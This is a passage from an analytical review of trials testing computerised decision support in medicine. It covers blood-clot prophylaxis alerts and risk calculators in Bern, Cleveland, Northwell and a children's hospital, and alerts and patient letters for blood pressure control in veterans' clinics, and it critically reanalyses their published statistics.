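Doctors never calculated a score for 348 of the 804 patients in the alert group, and for another 98 the score did not match the patient's chart. Of these 446 patients (55.5% of the group), 62.6% received appropriate prophylaxis, compared with 71.8% of the 358 patients whose scores matched their charts. Spirk and colleagues conclude that the alert most likely failed because so many doctors ignored it.

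That may be right, but the comparison of 62.6% with 71.8% is poor evidence for it. The two figures average out to 66.7%, the same as the control group. If calculating the score had improved care for the 358 patients, the other 446 must have received worse care than similar patients in the control group, and it is hard to see why an ignored alert would cause that. A simpler explanation is that the doctors who calculated the score were also more careful prescribers, or that they had easier patients.

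Two other features of the trial left little room for improvement. In Boston the program alerted doctors only about patients who lacked prophylaxis, whereas in Bern two patients in three were already getting the right care. Spirk and colleagues had expected a lower figure in the control group. Contamination may have raised it, since the trial randomised patients rather than doctors. (Tsaftaridis and colleagues also write that the alert raised overall prescribing from 63.1% to 70.4%, but elsewhere in the same account they say that prescribing did not differ.)

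### Cleveland: a calculator that doctors could skip

Rothberg and colleagues wanted a score that suited American patients, whose clot rates were lower than those in the Italian study behind the Padua score. They derived one from the records of 98,661 Cleveland Clinic patients, of whom 226 had a clot in hospital. They then compared the two scores in a separate group of patients using the C-statistic, which is the probability that a patient who had a clot scored higher than a patient who did not. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance. The new score's C-statistic was 0.79, against 0.63 for Padua.

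They then added the calculator to the standard set of admission orders. It computed the patient's risk from values in the record and showed it to the doctor, who was free to use it or not. The stepped-wedge trial ran in ten hospitals from October 2017 to February 2019, and the analysis covered 26,506 patients. The Cleveland Clinic's hospitals range from a 126-bed community hospital to a 1,400-bed academic centre, according to *Estimated Impact of Model-Guided Venous Thromboembolism Prophylaxis versus Physician Practice*.

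Once the calculator was available, doctors used it for 24% of patients. Appropriate prophylaxis rose from 43.1% to 48.8%, and the share of patients getting any prophylaxis fell from 73.5% to 65.2%. These raw percentages, which are the ones people quote, overstate the calculator's effect because they aren't adjusted for differences between hospitals or for changes over time, the usual weak point of a stepped-wedge trial. The adjusted odds ratio for appropriate prophylaxis was 1.11 (95% confidence interval 1.00 to 1.23), compared with 1.26 from the raw percentages. At the starting rate of 43.1%, the adjusted ratio implies a gain of about 2.6 percentage points instead of 5.7. For total prophylaxis, the adjusted odds ratio was 0.87 (0.78 to 0.97), which implies a fall of about 2.8 points instead of 8.3.

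The two adjusted changes are nearly equal in size, which fits the tool's purpose. If its only effect were to stop injections for some low-risk patients, appropriate prophylaxis would rise by exactly as much as total prophylaxis fell.

A fall of 2.8 points is about what one would expect if the calculator lowered prescribing by 12 points among the 24% of patients for whom doctors used it. Gunaratne and colleagues report a much larger gap of 28 points (47% of patients on prophylaxis against 75%) in the trial's per-protocol analysis, which is based on actual use of the calculator. Doctors probably opened the calculator more often for patients they were already inclined to leave untreated. Rothberg and colleagues had warned before the results were available that such an analysis "may introduce confounding".

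Clots among high-risk patients did not change detectably (odds ratio 0.72, interval 0.38 to 1.36), and neither did bleeding or length of stay. An unchanged clot rate would be a success for a tool that mostly withholds treatment, but the interval is too wide to establish that the rate was unchanged. The result also can't establish that withholding injections was safe, because the patients who lost them were mainly at low risk and the trial measured clots in high-risk patients.

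### Northwell: more prophylaxis, fewer clots and more deaths

Northwell Health, a hospital group in the New York area, put more effort into getting doctors to use its tool. Solomon, Dauber-Decker and colleagues (2023) describe its development in *Integrating Clinical Decision Support Into Electronic Health Record Systems*. The software filled in most of the IMPROVE-DD score from the patient's record and linked the result to an order for a suitable anticoagulant. It interrupted doctors when they were writing admission notes, placing orders and preparing the discharge. The team ran seven usability sessions, in which doctors said that a point total alone meant little, so the final version showed the risk as a percentage. Doctors could override the tool only if the patient was at high risk of bleeding or was not a medical patient, according to Tsaftaridis and colleagues, two of whom helped to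 run the trial.

The trial randomised four academic hospitals, two to the tool and two to usual care, and ran from December 2020 to January 2022. Patients were over 60 and had heart failure, respiratory failure, infection (including COVID-19), inflammatory disease or stroke. The investigators reported 77.8% adoption of the tool.

| Outcome | Tool (5,249 patients) | Usual care (5,450 patients) | Odds ratio (95% interval) |
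|---|---|---|---|
| Appropriate prophylaxis in hospital | 80.1% | 72.5% | 1.52 (1.39 to 1.67) |
| Appropriate prophylaxis at discharge | 13.6% | 7.5% | 1.93 (1.60 to 2.33) |
| Venous clots | 2.7% | 3.3% | 0.80 (0.64 to 1.00) |
| Arterial clots | 0.25% | 0.70% | 0.35 (0.19 to 0.67) |
| All clots | 2.9% | 4.0% | 0.71 (0.58 to 0.88) |
| Major bleeding | 0.15% | 0.22% | 0.69 (0.28 to 1.69) |
| Death from any cause | 9.1% | 7.0% | 1.32 (1.15 to 1.53) |

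Alex Spyropoulos, who developed the score and led the trial, told MDedge that this was the first time such a tool had "affected hard outcomes", but he overlooked the Boston alert. Janssen, which sells one of the anticoagulants doctors in the trial could prescribe, paid for part of the work.

The tool hospitals had about 58 fewer clots but about 110 more deaths than they would have had at the control hospitals' rates. Spyropoulos attributed the excess deaths to COVID-19, which 25.8% of patients had in the tool hospitals and 20.1% in the control hospitals, and said they were unrelated to the tool.

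The figures only partly support this explanation. If 20% of the COVID-19 patients in the control hospitals died, the death rate among the other patients there would be just under 4%. Raising the share of COVID-19 patients by 5.7 percentage points would then raise overall mortality by about 0.9 points, less than half of the 2.1-point gap. Even if every patient who died in the control hospitals had died of COVID-19, the imbalance would account for only 2.0 points. The investigators also found no difference in mortality between the tool and control hospitals among COVID-19 patients, so much of the excess was probably among other patients. The pandemic could still be the cause, because a hospital with more COVID-19 patients may have less staff time for the rest.

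Outside experts were wary of the trial's results. Elaine Hylek, the discussant at the conference where Spyropoulos presented the trial, suggested that differences in treatment, confounding and selection bias might explain the deaths. Gregory Piazza, who ran the staff-alert trials, praised the score but wanted more analysis of the mortality and more detail on the arterial clots. Sonderman and Wells, the harshest critics, reasoned that the tool was unlikely to have caused deaths, since clots fell and bleeding was rare. They concluded that the two groups of patients must have been dissimilar, which puts the fall in clots in doubt too.

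The fall is also larger than the extra prophylaxis can easily explain, as it was in Boston. Venous clots fell by 0.6 percentage points. The extra prophylaxis would account for less than 0.2 points, assuming that drugs prevent 30% of clots and that every additional patient with appropriate prophylaxis, in hospital and at discharge, would otherwise have had no drug.

Most of the reduction came from the COVID-19 patients. *Clinical Decision Support Tools Enhance Thromboprophylaxis in Older Covid 19 Patients*, by Spyropoulos and Koulas, reports that 4.9% of them had a clot with the tool and 9.3% without it. That is about 60 fewer clots than at the control rate. Subtracting these patients from the totals leaves rates of roughly 2.2% with the tool and 2.7% without it, a difference that chance could easily produce. The tool hardly changed what COVID-19 patients received on the ward. A conference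 abstract of the same title reports that 87.2% got appropriate prophylaxis with the tool and 84.9% without it. Discharge prescriptions for high-risk COVID-19 patients rose from 28.8% to 42.6%, but treating an extra 14% of them cannot halve the clot rate. Differences between hospitals in how they treated COVID-19, or in how hard they looked for clots, are at least as plausible an explanation as the tool.

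### Two hospitals against two

With only two hospitals in each arm, nobody can separate the effect of the tool from the effect of the hospital. Any other difference between the pairs that year, such as in local outbreaks, intensive care capacity or scan-ordering habits, would show up as a difference between the arms. Including 10,699 patients does not solve this problem, because there were too few clusters.

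The published confidence intervals do not appear to allow for this. Recalculating them from the percentages, as if the trial had randomised each patient separately, reproduces the intervals for prophylaxis in hospital, all clots and deaths almost to the second decimal. With some 2,700 patients per hospital, even an intracluster correlation of 0.001, a tenth of the typical value in primary care, gives a design effect of about 3.7. The interval for all clots would then widen from 0.58–0.88 to roughly 0.48–1.07, and the interval for deaths would be about 1.02–1.74. The excess of deaths would remain statistically significant, but the reduction in clots would not. These figures are only illustrative, because four hospitals are too few to estimate the true correlation. But a reader who dismisses the excess of deaths as a difference between hospitals has no good reason to credit the tool with the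 reduction in clots.

Exclusions made the groups even less comparable. According to the American College of Cardiology, there were 11,309 patients in the tool hospitals and 8,514 in the control hospitals before exclusions. The analysis kept 46% of the tool group and 64% of the control group. Sonderman and Wells explain that this was partly because the tool group lost patients whose doctors opted out of the tool or never considered prophylaxis. They count 8,743 medical patients in the tool hospitals who were not already on full-dose anticoagulants, of whom the analysis included 5,249, or 60%. Solomon and colleagues' adoption figure of 77.8% is based on 4,083 uses among those 5,249 patients, and it falls to 47% if all 8,743 are counted. The control hospitals had no tool to opt out of, so the two groups had different exclusions, and the resulting bias could run in either direction.

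*Multifaceted Intervention to Prevent Venous Thromboembolism* randomised 27 French hospitals, with 15,351 patients in the main period, to usual care or to a programme of lectures, posters, pocket cards and decision support. Clots occurred in 1.9% of patients in both groups, and death rates were similar, at 11.3% and 11.1%. The trial provides little evidence about the software, however, because only 2 of the 13 intervention hospitals managed to install the decision support, according to Tsaftaridis and colleagues. Dentali, Campanini and colleagues (2024), in *The Use of Risk Scores for Thromboprophylaxis in Medically Ill Patients*, describe the design of RICO, another trial, which tests the risk scores themselves.

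### Why doctors used one tool and skipped another

Rothberg and colleagues promoted the Cleveland calculator through local champions, repeated messages from the department of hospital medicine, and audits with feedback to doctors. Use still ranged from 5% in one hospital to 75% in another. They blamed the lack of any step that forced doctors to use the calculator and the difficulty of reaching thousands of doctors in hospitals with different cultures.

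After the trial, the Cleveland Clinic made the calculator a hard stop, so doctors had to acknowledge the computed risk before entering the rest of their orders. Gunaratne and colleagues followed 131,441 admissions from December 2020 to March 2023.

| Tool | When it appeared | Could doctors skip it? | Use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bern alert | 24 hours after admission | Yes, though it returned up to three times | Sound score for 44.5% of patients |
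| Cleveland calculator, trial | With the admission orders | Yes, freely | 24% |
| Northwell tool | At admission, ordering and discharge | Only for set reasons | 77.8% of analysed patients |
| Cleveland calculator, after the trial | With the admission orders | No, in principle | 90% |

The two Cleveland rows are the most informative pair because use almost quadrupled while the hospital group and the place in the workflow stayed the same. This is a before-and-after comparison, but the increase is too large to attribute to passing time. Even so, doctors at one hospital admitted 45% of patients without using the calculator. They could get round the hard stop by unticking the calculator or by admitting a patient without a standard order set, but these two methods did not account for every case.

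Northwell's tool had several advantages, so the trial cannot show which mattered. The registry entry, *A Universal Electronic Health Record-based IMPROVE DD VTE Risk Assessment Model* (2020), places the tool in the "required admission and discharge" workflow, and the tool filled in most of the score automatically. The pandemic probably also helped. Doctors used the tool for 96.8% of COVID-19 patients, which implies about 71% of the others. Its advice was also easier to accept than that of Cleveland's tool. Northwell's doctors were advised that patients over 60 needed anticoagulants, which many already believed, while Cleveland's doctors were often advised to leave a patient untreated.

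In the Cleveland follow-up, doctors followed the calculator less often when it put a patient at low risk. They ordered prophylaxis for 96% of high-risk patients, but also for 37% of low-risk patients, including 30% of those in the lowest band, whose risk was 0.2% to 0.3%. Gunaratne and colleagues suggest that the reasons were fear of lawsuits, distrust of the model, and confusion between having a risk factor and having a high risk. Among low-risk patients, those with an earlier clot had 4.6 times the odds of getting prophylaxis compared with those without one. Some of those orders may have been justified, because under IMPROVE-DD anyone over 60 with an earlier clot scores at least 4 and counts as high-risk.

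## A prediction model for blood clots in children that doctors seldom followed

Hospital doctors give many adults preventive anticoagulants they do not need, but children's doctors rarely prescribe these drugs. At Monroe Carell Jr. Children's Hospital at Vanderbilt, in Nashville, only 1.8% of children under usual care received them. Clots are much rarer in children than in adults, at 34 to 58 per 10,000 admissions, according to Faustino and Raffini's *Prevention of Hospital-Acquired Venous Thromboembolism in Children* (2017). But the rate has been rising, and a child with a clot typically needs injections twice a day for about three months, according to Vanderbilt Health.

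If most children need no prophylaxis and a few might benefit a lot, a prediction model could help doctors find those few. Shannon Walker, a specialist in children's blood diseases, and her colleagues tested this idea in the Children's Likelihood of Thrombosis (CLOT) trial. *Model-Guided Decision-Making for Thromboprophylaxis and Hospital-Acquired Thromboembolic Events Among Hospitalized Children* (Walker, French and colleagues, 2023) reports the results.

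### How the trial worked

The model is a logistic regression, a fixed equation that weights each risk factor and converts the total into a probability. Its developers built it from 111,352 admissions to the same hospital, 815 of which involved a clot, according to *A Real-time Risk-Prediction Model for Pediatric Venous Thromboembolic Events* (2021). The strongest of its 11 variables were an earlier clot, a central line (a tube into a large vein) and a heart condition, which were associated with 8.7, 4.9 and 4.0 times the odds of a clot respectively.

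The record system calculated each child's probability of a clot on admission and again every day, without anyone having to enter data. A child who had a central line inserted on the fourth day could therefore become high-risk then. The software filled in a typical value for any missing laboratory result, and lactate was missing in 65% of admissions.

A probability of 2.5% or more counted as high risk. Walker's team based this threshold on earlier patients' scores, hoping to include most children who would get a clot and exclude most who would not, according to the protocol (Walker, French and colleagues (2022), in *Use of a real-time risk-prediction model to identify pediatric patients at risk*). The median score on admission was 0.2%.

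When a doctor ordered an admission, a hidden alert in the record system generated a random number and assigned the child to a group. The software scored every child but withheld the control group's scores from the investigators (Borfitz, 2021, *Strategy For Reducing Blood Clots In Kids Put To Real-World Test*). Between November 2020 and January 2022, the system randomised 17,838 admissions. After excluding children who were already on anticoagulants, the investigators analysed 17,427, with 8,717 in the intervention group and 8,710 in the control group.

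On weekdays a haematologist from the research team read the records of high-risk children in the intervention group, decided who should have prophylaxis, and phoned or visited the treating doctors, who saw no pop-up themselves. Paediatricians had asked for this arrangement because they expected colleagues to ignore an on-screen recommendation until they had consulted a haematologist. CLOT therefore tested the model combined with a specialist's advice, and its alerts were more like the staff-delivered ones in the 25-hospital trial than the Boston pop-up.

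### How accurate the model was

Walker and colleagues report three measures of discrimination, or how well the model separated children who had clots from those who did not. The model flagged 50 of the 58 children with clots, a sensitivity of 0.86, and left 90% of the children without clots unflagged, a specificity of 0.90. The C statistic was 0.799, which means that a child with a clot had a higher score than a child without one about 80% of the time. The C statistic had been above 0.90 in the data used to develop and validate the model.

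These figures come from the control group alone, because the intervention could have distorted them in the other half. If the model correctly predicted a clot and doctors prevented it with heparin, the prediction would look like a false alarm in the data, so the model would appear less accurate the better the treatment worked.

The C statistic of 0.80 is hard to reconcile with the sensitivity and specificity if all three describe the same score. With that sensitivity and specificity, the model must have ranked the child with the clot higher in at least 77% of all pairs of one child with a clot and one without. In nearly all the other pairs, it flagged both children or neither. Ranking those pairs at random would give a C statistic of about 0.88, so 0.80 would mean the model ranked most of them the wrong way round. More likely, the C statistic describes the score at one moment, such as admission,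 while sensitivity and specificity count a flag at any time during the stay. If so, sensitivity and specificity are poor measures of how much warning doctors had.

These measures don't show how likely a flagged child is to have a clot. In the control group, children had clots in 50 of the 932 admissions that the model flagged, or 5.4%. That is about 50 times the rate in unflagged admissions (8 of 7,778). Walker said in Healio's *AI model could help identify children at higher risk for blood clots* (2024) that many doctors told the researchers they did not think a particular patient was at high risk. She took this as a failure to appreciate how the risk factors combine. But doctors could easily come to the same view from experience, because about 18 flagged children had no clot for each one who did.

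### From 974 flags to 74 treated children

Clots occurred in 77 admissions in the intervention group (0.9%) and 58 in the control group (0.7%). If the intervention had no effect, chance would produce a difference at least this large about one time in ten (P = .10). Healio's article reverses the two clot rates. Doctors started prophylaxis in 2.7% of the intervention group and 1.8% of the control group, so the programme changed the treatment of fewer than one child in a hundred.

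The model flagged 974 admissions in the intervention group, but the haematologists reviewed only 490 of them. Walker and colleagues attribute the gap to weekends and holidays, though short stays probably contributed too, since weekends make up only 29% of days and a child flagged on Saturday could still have been reviewed on Monday. The haematologists ruled out prophylaxis for 203 of the 490 children because they were very premature, had kidney impairment or a higher risk of bleeding, or were about to have major surgery or go home. The haematologists recommended it for the other 287, and doctors started it for 74 of them (25.8%).

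The table estimates how many clots there were to prevent at each stage, using the control group's 5.4% risk. The last column assumes that preventive drugs stop 30% of clots, the figure used for adults in earlier sections.

| Stage | Admissions | Clots expected without treatment | Clots prevented if all were treated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged by the model | 974 | 52 | 16 |
| Reviewed by a haematologist | 490 | 26 | 8 |
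| Recommended for prophylaxis | 287 | 15 | 5 |
| Treated | 74 | 4 | 1 |

The investigators planned the trial to detect a fall in the clot rate from 1.0% to 0.595%, which means about 35 fewer clots in a group of 8,717. Without treatment, the 74 treated children would have had about 4 clots in total, so even a perfect drug would have prevented far fewer than 35. Treating all 974 flagged children would have achieved the planned reduction only if the drugs prevented two-thirds of their clots.

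The plan also assumed too high a rate of clots under usual care, 1.0%. The rate was 0.73% in the data used to build the model and turned out to be 0.67% in the control group. At the control group's rate, the intervention group would have needed about 27 fewer clots than the control group, a reduction of nearly half, for the trial to have an 80% chance of a significant result.

Doctors' refusal of the advice does not seem to be the main reason for the failure, although Walker and colleagues chiefly blame it. Of the 71 clots among flagged children in the intervention group, 55 occurred in children whom the haematologists either never reviewed or judged unsuitable for treatment, and only 16 among the 287 for whom they recommended prophylaxis. Even if every doctor had agreed and the drugs had worked perfectly, the intervention group would have had 61 clots, still more than the control group.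 Weekend reviews might have helped as much as more persuasive phone calls, but some of the unreviewed children would also have been unsuitable for treatment.

The programme is unlikely to have caused harm. The intervention group had 19 more clots than the control group, but only 16 clots occurred among the children its recommendations concerned. Even if the recommendations had caused all 16, they could not account for the whole excess, so chance is the best explanation.

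### Why the treated children had more clots

Walker and colleagues also ran an as-treated analysis of only the high-risk children, grouping them by the care they received rather than by their assigned trial group.

| High-risk children | Clots | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Control group | 50 of 932 | 5.4% |
| Prophylaxis recommended but not started | 9 of 213 | 4.2% |
| Prophylaxis recommended and started | 7 of 74 | 9.5% |

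In the table, the clot rate is more than twice as high among children who received prophylaxis, but this doesn't show that the drugs raised the risk. Randomisation only determined whose records a haematologist might read. Doctors chose which of the 287 children to treat, and they left some untreated because the child was about to go home or would probably have the central line removed within 24 hours. Those children had less time to develop a clot in hospital, or were about to lose one of its main causes, so their rate would have been lower with or without drugs. The treated children also had higher predicted risks (a median of 9.0%, against 7.9% for the untreated).

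Adjusting for predicted risk shrinks the difference. Compared with the control group, treated children then had 1.58 times the odds of a clot (95% confidence interval 0.62 to 3.50), and children whose doctors declined had 0.84 times the odds (0.38 to 1.67). The adjustment cannot remove the problem, because doctors know much more about a child than the equation's 11 variables. The control group is also a poor comparison, because it includes the kinds of children who went unreviewed or were unsuitable for treatment in the intervention group, where their clot rate was 8.0%.

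This bias, called confounding by indication, is common in research on preventive drugs. Betensky, Azzam and colleagues (2026), in *ASH ISTH 2026 guidelines for Anticoagulant Prophylaxis of Pediatric Patients at Risk*, pooled ten observational studies of injured children and found clots with symptoms in 1.9% of those on prophylaxis and 0.1% of the rest. The rate was nineteen times higher with prophylaxis because doctors had given heparin to the most badly injured children, who were already at higher risk of clots.

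### Were the doctors right to decline?

Accounts of the doctors' reasons differ somewhat. Walker and colleagues list discharges, line removals and objections from other specialists involved in the child's care. Walker told Healio that fear of bleeding was one of the main reasons, but she told Vanderbilt Health that the main one was that doctors believed the child did not need prophylaxis. Teams in some departments readily agreed to follow the recommendations, while those in others said they never would. Teams that had seen more clots were more willing.

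Doctors had reason to be sceptical about the treatment, although a blanket refusal ignores the individual child. When Faustino and Raffini reviewed the evidence in 2017, none of nine randomised trials of ways to prevent clots around children's central lines had found a significant benefit. Betensky and colleagues, who wrote a guideline for two international societies of blood specialists, found only one randomised trial in hospitalised children in general. It had 186 participants and stopped early because recruitment was slow. Clots occurred in 12% of the children on an anticoagulant and 10% of the others. The guideline suggests not giving anticoagulants to prevent clots in hospitalised children, based on low-certainty evidence, or in critically ill children, based on very low-certainty evidence.

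Walker argues that doctors overestimate the risk of bleeding. Three of the 74 treated children had minor bleeds and none had a major one, but with so few children, the true rate of major bleeding could still be as high as about 4%. The investigators did not record bleeding in untreated children, so the two groups cannot be compared. Betensky and colleagues cite a major bleeding rate of 1.3% among children taking anticoagulants to prevent a second clot around a central line. Some of those children were on full treatment doses, so preventive doses may be safer. But if the drugs prevent 30% of clots, treating 100 children at 5.4% risk prevents only 1.6 clots, and a major bleeding rate near 1.3% would cancel much of that benefit.

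The case for treatment is stronger if the drugs work better in some children than in others. In a trial that randomised 51 critically ill children with central lines, the anticoagulant enoxaparin cut clots with symptoms by 87%, but the confidence interval was wide, from 4% to 98%. In an observational study, Anthony Sochet, an intensive care specialist, found that ventilated children on prophylaxis had 80% lower odds of a clot. Betensky and colleagues accept that some critically ill children might benefit, particularly those over a year old with a central line and a low risk of bleeding. They call for trials that use risk scores to select high-risk children. Their guideline leaves out heart patients, who probably made up many of the children flagged in CLOT, since a cardiology consultation raises the score.

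Age may also matter. Half of the admissions in CLOT were of children under two. According to *COVID-19 pandemic and enrollment of critically Ill children in randomized clinical trials*, enoxaparin appeared to work differently in infants and older children in the 51-patient trial. That trial's investigators have been recruiting for a larger trial since May 2022, with a different dose for infants.

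## Alerts against patient letters for blood pressure in veterans' clinics

Few doctors doubt that treating high blood pressure prevents strokes and heart failure, but it is hard to get enough treatment to people who feel well. A blood pressure reading gives the pressure when the heart contracts (systolic) over the pressure when it relaxes (diastolic), in millimetres of mercury (mm Hg). In the early 2000s the American target for most people was below 140/90. Only 31% of people with high blood pressure met it, according to *Studies Recommend Multiple Approaches for Hypertension Control*, a research bulletin from the Department of Veterans Affairs, which runs clinics for former members of the armed forces.

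*When more is not better* (2008) gives two possible reasons for poor blood pressure control: patients do not take their drugs, or doctors do not increase the treatment. The second is clinical inertia, which *Clinical inertia* (2001) defines as failure to start or intensify treatment when it is indicated. The article attributes inertia to doctors overestimating the care they give, using weak excuses to leave treatment alone, and lacking training and organisation aimed at reaching targets. *Treatment Intensification in a Hypertension Telemanagement Trial* (Crowley, Smith and colleagues, 2011) cites a study of about 46,000 clinic visits in which doctors did not intensify treatment at 87% of visits where blood pressure was high.

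*Clinical inertia* recommends reminders as part of the solution when doctors fail to intensify treatment that needs it. But a reminder to the doctor does little about patients not taking their tablets, whereas a letter to the patient might help with both problems.

### One alert and one letter in Tennessee

Roumie and colleagues tested computerised alerts and patient letters in a trial, published in 2006, of 182 clinicians and 1,341 of their patients at ten veterans' clinics in the Tennessee Valley. Every patient had had at least two blood pressure readings above 140/90 within six months while taking only one blood pressure drug, so most were obvious candidates for a higher dose or a second drug. The researchers found them by searching a regional database, according to *Improving Practice Patterns for the Treatment of Hypertension*, MedPath's copy of the trial's registry entry. Using a database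 search left staff little chance to choose patients to suit a particular trial group.

The trial was cluster randomised, so all of a clinician's patients were in the same group. The letter advised patients to take their drugs as prescribed, change their habits and talk to their clinician.

| Group | Clinician received | Patient received | Mean pressure at six months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Link | E-mailed link to the national guideline | Nothing | 145/78 |
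| Link and alert | The same link, plus an alert about the patient | Nothing | 146/76 |
| Link, alert and letter | The same link and alert | A letter | 138/75 |

Patients in the letter group were 1.31 times as likely to reach the systolic pressure target as patients in the link group (95% confidence interval 1.06 to 1.62). If 40 in every 100 patients reached it with the link alone, about 52 would reach it with the alert and letter, with a confidence interval of 42 to 65.

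Mean pressure at the start was 157/83, so systolic pressure fell by about 12 mm Hg even in the link group. An e-mailed link is unlikely to have caused that fall. Blood pressure varies from day to day, so people chosen because their recent readings were high will usually have lower ones later (regression to the mean). Ordinary care over the six months will also have helped. If the clinics had only compared readings before and after switching on the alert, they would have credited it with a fall of 11 mm Hg, although its effect in the randomised comparison was about zero.

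### What three groups can and cannot separate

According to its registry entry, the trial aimed to measure the relative contribution of each component. Each group received everything the previous group received plus one addition, so comparing consecutive groups shows the effect of that addition. Adding the alert to the link made no detectable difference, but adding the letter to both made a difference of 8 mm Hg in systolic pressure.

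The published ratio of 1.31 compares the third group with the first, so it measures the combined effect of the alert and the letter. The alert achieved nothing by itself, but no group received the letter without the alert, so the letter may or may not have worked just as well alone. It may have worked because the clinician had recently seen an alert about the same patient and was ready to act when the patient brought up the subject. A clinic deciding whether to pay for the software needs to know which explanation is right, and this trial can't settle that. HSR&D's bulletin reports the conclusion that programmes aimed at both patients and clinicians "achieve optimal results", which goes further than the design allows, because nobody tested a programme aimed at patients only.

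The alert was also a one-time message, according to HSR&D, so the result is weak evidence about alerts that reappear at every visit until someone deals with the problem.

Clustering reduced statistical precision much less here than in the Northwell trial, which compared two hospitals with two others. With about seven patients per clinician, even an intracluster correlation of 0.05 gives a design effect of only 1.3.

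### Missing readings and a missing explanation

The researchers had no six-month blood pressure reading for 27% of the patients. The missing readings matter more than usual because a letter telling patients to see their clinician could change who comes back to be measured.

As a rough calculation, suppose that 27% of patients were missing from each group. If the letter did nothing for the missing patients, the letter group's advantage over the link group would shrink from 7 mm Hg to about 5. To eliminate the advantage, the missing patients in the letter group would need a mean systolic pressure 19 mm Hg higher than those missing from the link group. That is hard to believe, so the missing readings probably did no more than exaggerate the benefit. They would be more worrying if many more patients were missing from the letter group than from the others.

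Roumie and colleagues recorded whether clinicians intensified treatment, but they could not detect any mechanism behind the lower pressures. Presumably, then, prescriptions did not clearly rise, and the letter did not overcome clinical inertia, the problem that the alert was meant to solve. Patients may instead have taken their existing medication more reliably or eaten less salt. But the extra fall of 8 mm Hg is an average over everyone who was sent a letter, including those who ignored it. If half of them acted on it, their pressure must have fallen by an extra 16 mm Hg, which is a lot to expect from one letter. The letter may well have helped, but chance probably exaggerated its effect.

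### Letters without an alert

Later trials sent patients letters without alerting their doctors. Kaboli, Howren and colleagues (2018), in *Efficacy of Patient Activation Interventions With or Without Financial Incentives*, report one such trial from 13 veterans' clinics. Its 598 patients had blood pressure above target and were not taking a thiazide, a cheap diuretic that guidelines recommended as a first choice. The letter arrived one to three weeks before an appointment, gave the patient's own readings and target, and suggested asking about a thiazide. A second group was also offered a refund of six months' charges for the drug, and $20 for a postcard signed by the clinician to confirm the discussion. A third group received all of this and a phone call from a health educator.

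| Group | On a thiazide after the first visit | On a thiazide at 12 months | At target pressure at 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| No letter | 9.7% | 22.5% | 27.5% |
| Letter | 24.5% | 25.7% | 33.1% |
| Letter and payment | 25.8% | 27.0% | 33.6% |
| Letter, payment and call | 32.8% | 30.9% | 39.0% |

So a letter can change what doctors prescribe without any alert. Its effect on prescribing then faded, mainly because the group without letters caught up. The letter seems to have brought forward many prescriptions that doctors would have written within the year anyway. Blood pressure control improved significantly only in the group that also got the payment and the call (odds ratio 1.73, interval 1.06 to 2.83). A worthwhile benefit from the letter alone is possible but unproven (odds ratio 1.33, interval 0.82 to 2.17). These patients were probably more willing than most, since only 598 of the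 2,853 eligible people joined.

*Effectiveness of Mailed Patient Activation Letters for Blood Pressure Control* (2025) reported more discouraging results. The trial, at a large academic medical centre, compared no letter with two kinds of letter. One suggested medication changes that an algorithm had worked out for the patient. The other, closer to the Tennessee letter, advised patients to talk to their clinician about their blood pressure. Neither letter shortened the time until patients either had treatment intensified or reached their blood pressure target. The hazard ratios were 0.86 (0.65 to 1.14) for the letter with drug suggestions and 0.78 (0.59 to 1.03) for the plain one, where a figure below 1 means slower progress. Patients sent the plain letter had treatment intensified at half the rate of those sent no letter, a result so odd that chance may be the best explanation.

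This comparison can't show whether the Tennessee letter would have worked without the alert, because the clinics, letters and decades all differ. But a clinic that only posts a single letter should not expect blood pressure to fall by 8 mm Hg.

### Crossing two interventions

A factorial design includes the group that the Tennessee trial lacked. It tests two interventions by giving some patients neither, some the first, some the second and some both. Murray, Harris and colleagues (2004) used this design in *Failure of computerized treatment suggestions to improve health outcomes of outpatients*, a trial of 712 patients with high blood pressure. The computer showed treatment suggestions to the doctor writing the order, the pharmacist filling the prescription, both or neither. The table shows the share of patients whose care changed in line with the suggestions.

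| | Pharmacist saw nothing | Pharmacist saw suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor saw nothing | 26% | 25% |
| Doctor saw suggestions | 29% | 35% |

Showing suggestions to doctors raised the share by 3 points when pharmacists did not see them and by 10 points when pharmacists did. The average, 6.5 points, is the main effect, and it uses data from all 712 patients. The 7-point difference between the two effects is the interaction, which measures whether one intervention works better when combined with the other. Detecting an interaction takes about four times as many patients as detecting a main effect of the same size. Here the differences between the four groups could have been due to chance (p = 0.13), and the groups did not differ in blood pressure or quality of life.

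Bosworth, Olsen and colleagues (2009), in *Patient education and provider decision support to control blood pressure*, tested advice to clinicians and education for patients, separately and together, at a veterans' clinic in Durham, North Carolina. They first randomised the clinicians, so that at each visit 17 received treatment recommendations computed for that patient and the other 15 received a plain reminder. According to *Veterans' study to improve the control of hypertension (V-STITCH)*, the researchers then randomised the 588 patients to usual care or to a nurse's phone call every two months for two years. The calls covered taking medication and changing habits, and the nurse tailored them to each patient. The researchers had predicted that either intervention alone would increase the proportion of patients with controlled blood pressure by 10% and that the two together would increase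 it by 25%, more than the sum of their separate effects.

There was no significant difference between the control group and any of the other three groups. The control clinicians also had reminders, so the trial tested whether computed advice works better than a plain prompt. There was no sign that it does, but this does not mean that reminders are useless.

Blood pressure control rose from 40.1% to 54.4% among patients who got the phone calls (p = 0.03) and from 38.2% to 43.9% among the rest (p = 0.38). Bosworth and colleagues conclude that the calls improved outcomes over time, while acknowledging that the groups did not differ significantly. But a significant change in one group and a non-significant change in the other do not show that the calls made a difference. The gains differ by 8.6 percentage points, and the two p-values imply a margin of error of about 18 points either way, so the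 calls could have done slight harm or brought a large benefit. Some patients got education while their clinicians got only a reminder, which is the 
closest match to the group missing in Tennessee, but the trial was too small to give a useful answer.

A later trial in Durham suggests that two interventions are not necessarily better than one. It randomised 593 veterans to nurse-led behavioural support, drug management by doctors who received computer-generated advice, both, or usual care. Crowley and colleagues reported that each intervention alone improved blood pressure control at 12 months but not at 18 months. The combination did not significantly improve control compared with usual care at either time.

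### Choosing a drug or adding one

Some alerts failed to lower blood pressure because they did not prompt doctors to give more treatment. LeRoi Hicks and colleagues ran a trial in 14 primary care practices in the Boston area, seven with decision support and seven without. When a doctor in a practice with decision support entered a blood pressure reading, the computer recommended which drugs to prefer, taking into account conditions such as diabetes, heart failure and kidney failure. The trial followed 2,027 patients for 18 months.

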